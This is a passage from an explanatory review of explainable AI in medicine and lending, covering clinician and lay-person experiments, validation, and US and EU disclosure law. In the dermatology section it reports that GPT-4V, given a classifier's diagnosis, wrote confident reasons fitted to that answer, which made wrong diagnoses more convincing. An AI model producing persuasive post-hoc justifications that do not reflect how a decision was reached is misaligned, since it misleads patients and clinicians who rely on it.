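The studies above changed the predictions or added an explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when the explanation is wrong. Its model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The explanations use a form of Shapley value, with separate values for single features and for pairs of features, such as a recent dose and the blood glucose that followed it.

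Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, and the researchers compared these with the choices of three specialists:

| Clinicians saw | Average difference from the specialists (units) | Confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Data and recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Data, dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The improvement from the first row to the last was statistically significant, but the part due to the explanation was not. Most of the overall improvement came from less experienced clinicians. Some of it could come from practice, because the clinicians saw the same cases at each stage, at least a week apart. Confidence rose among experienced clinicians too, although their doses hardly changed.

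For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations so that the numbers were attached to the wrong features. A specialist review made sure that none of the shuffled explanations made medical sense by chance. The clinicians saw the model's real recommendations with these false explanations, and nobody told them about the change. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for less experienced clinicians.

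This shows that the clinicians responded to the content of the explanation, not just to its presence. It is harder to tell whether they responded badly, because the researchers measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence. A doctor who sees nonsensical reasons should become less confident, but this would lower her score. Ten cases and eight clinicians are also too few to measure the effect precisely.

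The explanations in the main experiment are also a questionable safeguard because they had been adjusted to fit specialists' judgement. Three specialists reviewed early versions, and the team turned their objections into rules that penalise medically implausible attributions. In one example, a patient's blood glucose had been higher after their insulin before lunch was halved. This counted towards lowering the next dose in the original explanation, but towards raising it in the corrected one. After the changes, the explanation's top ten features included 80.6% of those the specialists considered most important, up from 58.6%.

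But the rules changed only the explanations, not the network that recommends the doses. If the original attribution was a poor estimate, the correction may have improved it, but if the network really did lower the dose in response to rising glucose, the correction hid a dangerous fault. The experiment with shuffled explanations paired real recommendations with bad reasons. Correcting explanations with rules could pair bad recommendations with plausible reasons, and a hospital would also need to know how clinicians respond to those.

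### Should validation replace explanation?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021, before most of these experiments, that clinicians should not depend on explanations of individual predictions. Their paper, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, recommends testing models thoroughly on new patients, both at the hospital where a model was developed and elsewhere. They call such testing "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability" (quoted by Nicolson and colleagues).

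Ghassemi and colleagues start from the gap between what an explanation shows and what a reader takes it to mean. When a heat map highlights part of a lung, the doctor has to decide whether the model detected something sensible there, and she is likely to assume that it detected what she would have looked for. The explanation is also an approximation with its own errors, so she has to judge a second uncertain output as well as the model's prediction. They compare models with drugs such as paracetamol, which doctors prescribe without fully knowing how it works because trials have shown that it is safe and effective. They still see a use for explanations in finding faults during development and in auditing a model across many cases.

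The experiments give limited support to the common reply that clinicians will not use a model they cannot understand. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a review from April 2026, holds that recommendations have to be interpretable to gain doctors' trust, particularly in life-or-death situations. But neurosurgeons and sonographers changed many of their answers after seeing a prediction with no explanation, and explanations did not make the sonographers trust the model more. Even where explanations do increase trust, a hospital would want this only if the model deserved it, and the hospital would have to validate the model to find out.

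The asthma model and the COVID-19 networks are a more serious objection. They show that validation on past records is not enough, because testing on further patients can miss a dangerous pattern or a shared shortcut. But they don't show that a doctor needs an attribution for each patient, because researchers found both faults by studying the models before anyone used them for care. A trial in which the model influenced treatment could also have exposed the asthma problem, but it would have put patients at a risk that inspecting the model avoids.

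Validation also measures accuracy only across groups of patients, a limit that matters more at the bedside. If a model is right for 90% of patients, a doctor still doesn't know whether her patient is one of the other 10%. The hope of getting this information is probably the best reason to want explanations of single cases, but so far attributions have not provided it. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, the network's own confidence predicted its errors better than the concentration of its heat maps did. Measures of uncertainty, which developers can validate like any other prediction, may therefore be more useful to show the doctor.

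Ghassemi and colleagues criticised current methods, and better ones might succeed. The small studies with similar cases or with evidence on both sides leave this possible. To test it, researchers need to include wrong predictions and assign them carefully. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a 2026 experiment with chest X-rays, used 18 correct and six incorrect recommendations. But each X-ray always came with the same recommendation, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of a wrong recommendation from that of a difficult image. They could solve this by giving half of the participants the correct recommendation for an image and the other half a wrong one.

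Some recent advice to clinicians puts validation first. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, published in August 2026, lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool. They include which decision the tool changes, whether its developers studied similar patients, what they compared it with, and what happens when it is wrong. None of the seven is about whether the tool explains its predictions.

Like a drug, an attribution shown to a doctor may help, harm or do nothing, so its effect needs testing separately from the model's. None of the 51 studies in the 2026 review measured how the explanations affected patients, or followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to distrust the model.

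## What attributions offer patients and loan applicants

A doctor can check an attribution against her training and the other evidence about a patient. The patient usually can't do this, and a refused applicant has no access to the bank's model or to other people's applications. But both know things about themselves that the software may have wrong, and both have to live with the decision. They may want a reason for it for several purposes, which call for different information:

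| Purpose | What the person needs to know | What an attribution provides |
|---|---|---|
| To understand the output | Why it is higher or lower than she expected | The factors that set her apart from a comparison group |
| To contest an error | What the model was told about her | The entries that counted most, right or wrong |
| To change the outcome | A change she can make that would be enough | Some candidates, with no guarantee that any of them works |
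| To consent to treatment | How reliable the prediction is, and what the alternatives are | Almost nothing |

Attributions are best suited to the first purpose. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on credit scoring, points out that people most need an explanation when an outcome conflicts with what they expected. An applicant who thought her finances were in order learns from an attribution that her missed payment added 23 of the 54 points between the starting figure and her risk.

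Attributions can help an applicant contest an error, but only if the error has made her look unusual. Take the additive bank score again, with its pass mark of 60, and suppose the applicant earns 70,000 but the bank has recorded 50,000, the average income. With a debt of 35,000 and one missed payment, she scores 50 and the bank refuses her. Relative to the average applicant, the attributions are −15 for her debt, −12 for her missed payment and 0 for her income. A letter listing the main reasons would therefore include only the debt and the missed payment, both of which are recorded correctly. With her true income she would have scored 90. Because the error that led to the refusal has an attribution of zero, she could find it only by seeing all the data the bank used. A patient has the same problem if her record omits an earlier illness and the model treats her as an ordinary case.

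Attributions at best suggest where to look for ways to change the outcome, and a patient who lowers her predicted risk may not be any healthier.

Consent depends on facts about the prediction and the treatment. Suppose a network rates a mole as a probable melanoma and a doctor proposes to remove it. The patient needs to know how often the network is right about moles like hers, what the operation involves and what might happen if she waits, none of which she can learn from a heat map over the mole.

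Patients may have different priorities for explanations than clinicians, who mostly want them to check a prediction and justify their decisions. The public's preference for Occlusion-1 over SHAP doesn't show what a patient would use an explanation for.

### Moles, heat maps and fluent text

Many people now read AI explanations about their health with no doctor present. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) cites a poll in which one in three people used AI for advice on their physical or mental health. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested how explanations affect such readers. They ran their experiments in 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The figures below come from the preprint. Digital Health Insights gives the same figures from the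 published article for text explanations and for most of the prediction-only results, but none for heat maps.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Each person judged 12 images, drawn from a set divided equally between the two diagnoses and between lighter and darker skin. The AI was always right about ten of the images and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of help:

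- The prediction alone, with the model's confidence.
- The prediction with a Grad-CAM heat map.
- The prediction with three similar images that had the same diagnosis as the prediction.
- The prediction with a short text by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Help | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
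| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The heat map made very little difference. When the AI was right, people who saw the map gained 0.9 points more than those who saw the prediction alone, and when it was wrong, they lost 0.7 points more. Both differences could easily be chance. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, since the data for correct predictions are compatible with anything from a 7-point loss to a 9-point gain. But the maps showed no sign of helping people notice the AI's mistakes, which agrees with the results for hospital clinicians in the JAMA trial.

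Text led to a larger gain than the prediction alone when the prediction was right, and a larger loss when it was wrong. The gap between the results for right and wrong predictions was 34.5 points with text and 23.2 with the prediction alone, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was statistically significant by itself, so the evidence for each is weaker.

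Text still gave the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, each of the four kinds of help would lower people's accuracy overall once the AI was right less than about 61 to 63% of the time. At 50%, the prediction alone would lower it by 3.0 points and the text by about 3.9. A patient who asks an app about a mole rarely knows whether the app is accurate enough to help.

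With AI help of any kind, overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but nearly all of the improvement came from people mistaking fewer ordinary moles for melanomas. Accuracy on ordinary moles rose by about 11 points. On melanomas it rose by half a point, which could be chance, so the AI did not clearly help people catch more cancers.

### Reasons written to fit an answer

In this experiment, a separate network made the diagnosis, and the researchers gave GPT-4V that diagnosis with the photograph and asked for the reasons. GPT-4V had no information about how the network had reached its diagnosis, so it could only look for features in the photograph that fitted it. Its explanations were therefore not attributions. When the network mistook a nevus for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a plausible sign of melanoma and supported the wrong diagnosis.

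Xu and colleagues say the text explanations rarely invented signs, but often cited ones that were ambiguous or only partly present. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how much they would support a diagnosis. Their ratings show that readers were little safer with a good explanation, because an accurate description of a mole can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was one the dermatologists rated as good, people with text lost 12 points more than people with heat maps. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people with text still gained about 11 points more than people with heat maps. These are two of several comparisons, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

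Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that participants were also more confident in their wrong answers when they had read a text. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who co-led the study, also co-wrote the 2021 paper that called explanations of individual predictions a false hope.

The instructions to GPT-4V may have made this worse. The researchers told it to be brief and to list only signs it was certain of, and they acknowledge that this may have produced a confident tone. GPT-4V is also an old model. A text that mentioned the signs against the diagnosis might have had a different effect. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu as saying that a good health AI should sometimes tell people not to rely heavily on its answer. He would like such systems to help patients bring observations and questions to an appointment instead of a verdict.

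The participants, who were not patients, judged photographs of strangers' skin without knowing the strangers' ages or whether the moles had changed. Someone worried about her own mole might read the explanation more carefully, or might cling to the answer she hopes for.

### Physicians who had little to lose

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the same four kinds of help but a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Most showed one of four conditions, such as Lyme disease, and the rest showed one of 30 other common skin conditions. On average, the AI diagnosed 79% of the images correctly. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct for only 11.5% of the images. The table shows how many percentage points they gained with AI.

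| Help | First diagnosis correct | Any of three diagnoses correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| With heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| With similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| With text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

The safest conclusion is that the prediction produced the improvement and that no explanation clearly added to it. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. This is true of the first diagnosis, but the differences between the four groups could be due to chance, and physicians with heat maps gained most by the more generous measure.

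Xu and colleagues' main finding is that wrong AI predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. They take this as evidence that expertise protects against bad advice, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen by 15 or 20 points. Accuracy also misses most of the potential harm. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but her accuracy stays at zero.

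The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This comparison is better evidence that experience matters, although it depends partly on how the researchers defined deference. They called a participant deferential if she was correct only on images that the AI also got right. Among lay people, the deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI (65.8%, versus 72.5% for the others), and Xu and colleagues conclude that AI most easily misleads the people who most need help.

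Some of this pattern would appear even if nobody followed the AI's advice. Each lay participant saw two images on which the AI was wrong. Someone who ignores the AI and is right 80% of the time has a 4% chance of getting both wrong, while someone who is right 60% of the time has a 16% chance. The weaker participant is therefore four times as likely to be labeled deferential. For a physician who is right 11.5% of the time, the chance is 78%, so the label is very weak evidence that she deferred to the AI.

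Text had one advantage for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with it than without AI, even when the AI was wrong. Knowing when they are unsure may help physicians decide when to refer patients to a dermatologist.

### Seeing the answer first

Half of the participants in each experiment made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The others saw the AI's answer first and then reconsidered with the answer hidden. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants averaged 8.4 points higher when the AI came first, which could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group with text. The order did not clearly affect final accuracy in either experiment.

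Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This precaution is sensible and takes little effort, but the evidence for it here is weaker than the university suggests, especially since it relies on the same definition of deference. The precaution is also hard to apply outside a clinic. A person who photographs her mole and asks an app about it sees the app's answer first, unless the app asks for hers.

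### What a US lender has to disclose

A refused loan applicant has a clearer legal claim to reasons than most patients do. The CFPB commentary on the US rule does not fix the number of principal reasons a lender must give. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes two other rules, which bar a lender from simply saying that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or required score, but do not require it to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that she had lived at her address too briefly.

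A bank could therefore take the attributions from the loan example, remove the numbers and write "missed payment, debt, income". If the attributions correctly identify what the model used, this list probably meets the duty. But it leaves out most of what makes an attribution informative, including the size of each share, the comparison group and the third of the rise in risk that came from combinations.

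Correctness is the difficult condition. As earlier examples showed, a list can look right and still name a feature the model never uses, or change when the software runs again. The applicant cannot detect either problem from her letter, so the duty protects her only if the lender has tested its method or a regulator checks it.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders who use complex algorithms to refuse applicants must still give specific reasons. The agency's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The 67 documents it withdrew also included a 2023 circular on the proper use of its sample refusal forms, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025).

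The withdrawal left the credit regulation in place, so a lender still has to give specific reasons even if it cannot explain its model. However, there is no longer an official document applying this duty to complex algorithms. According to *Federal Agency Interpretation*, a summary by the National Consumer Law Center, the agency did not question the content of any of the documents it withdrew. It withdrew them because its policy was now to avoid issuing guidance, and it said it would review whether to reinstate some.

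### What European law adds

European law requires more than a list of factors. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case (C-203/22) in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract based on a poor credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She later obtained a score that showed very good credit, but Dun & Bradstreet would not explain how it had produced the first one, claiming the details were trade secrets.

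According to Bauer and colleagues, the court held that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles her to all relevant information about the procedure and principles the firm applied to her data to reach the result. The firm must provide this information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", and trade secrecy does not automatically defeat her claim.

A list of top attributions would probably not be enough, because it shows which data counted most but does not describe a procedure. Bauer and colleagues think the court meant something closer to a counterfactual, which would show the person what she could change to get a different score. In the additive example, the bank could tell the applicant that 15,000 more in income would have got her the loan. The woman in Austria also had two very different scores, so she might first want to know which of her data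 had changed between them. Comparing the two records would show this better than an attribution relative to the average customer.

Bauer and colleagues add that the right could in principle extend to the model's learned parameters, if these helped the person understand and contest the result. That depends on the model. The applicant could use the three weights of the additive score to check the bank's arithmetic, find the effect of a wrong entry and calculate every change that would get her approved. She would learn nothing from the parameters of a model with hundreds of decision trees.

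Two other EU laws add duties of their own. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive entitles an applicant to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks, and to ask for a review of the decision. Attributions can identify the main variables, but they do not cover the risks, such as how often the model is wrong. (California has approved rules that will require businesses to notify people before using automated decision-making, to let them opt out and to let them appeal, but these also concern much more than which features mattered.)

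Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Attributions don't show the system's role, because they are the same whether a loan officer reviewed the score carefully, approved it without reading it or had no power to overrule it. They also explain only the score, which is one part of the decision.

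The Act takes effect in stages, so a person who wants to use this right first has to check whether it already applies to her case. As adopted in 2024, the article covers only the high-risk systems listed in one annex. That list includes credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The article doesn't cover most diagnostic software, which counts as high-risk because it is a medical device rather than because it is on the list.

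The table compares the duties for the two people. The answers for the European laws are interpretations, since the texts do not mention attributions.

| Duty | Would top attributions be enough for a refused applicant? | Does it help a patient? |
|---|---|---|
| US credit rules | Probably, if they are faithful to the model | No, they apply only to credit |
| GDPR, after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling | Probably not without the procedure or a counterfactual | Perhaps, if the software in effect makes the decision |
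| Consumer Credit Directive | No, the logic and risks would be missing | No, it applies only to credit |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No, the system's role would be missing | Perhaps for triage, but rarely for diagnosis |

Attributions offer patients less than they offer loan applicants, mainly because a doctor usually makes the final decision. If she considers a prediction alongside her own examination, rules about automated decisions may not apply, even if she follows the prediction. The patient can ask for reasons, but the doctor will give her own, which may not mention the model.

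An applicant cannot check the explanation a lender gives her, even if the lender meets every duty. The lender chooses the method, the baseline and the wording, and it benefits from reasons that sound fair and reveal little. Bauer and colleagues point out that lenders also know that what they tell one customer is unlikely to stay confidential. They propose that a trusted intermediary between consumers and scoring companies produce the explanations. If the intermediary could run the models itself, it could test whether the stated reasons were faithful and tell an applicant how a particular change would affect her result. A patient's doctor may not be able to fill this role, since most of the clinicians in the cachexia study could not use the attribution to judge the recommendation themselves.
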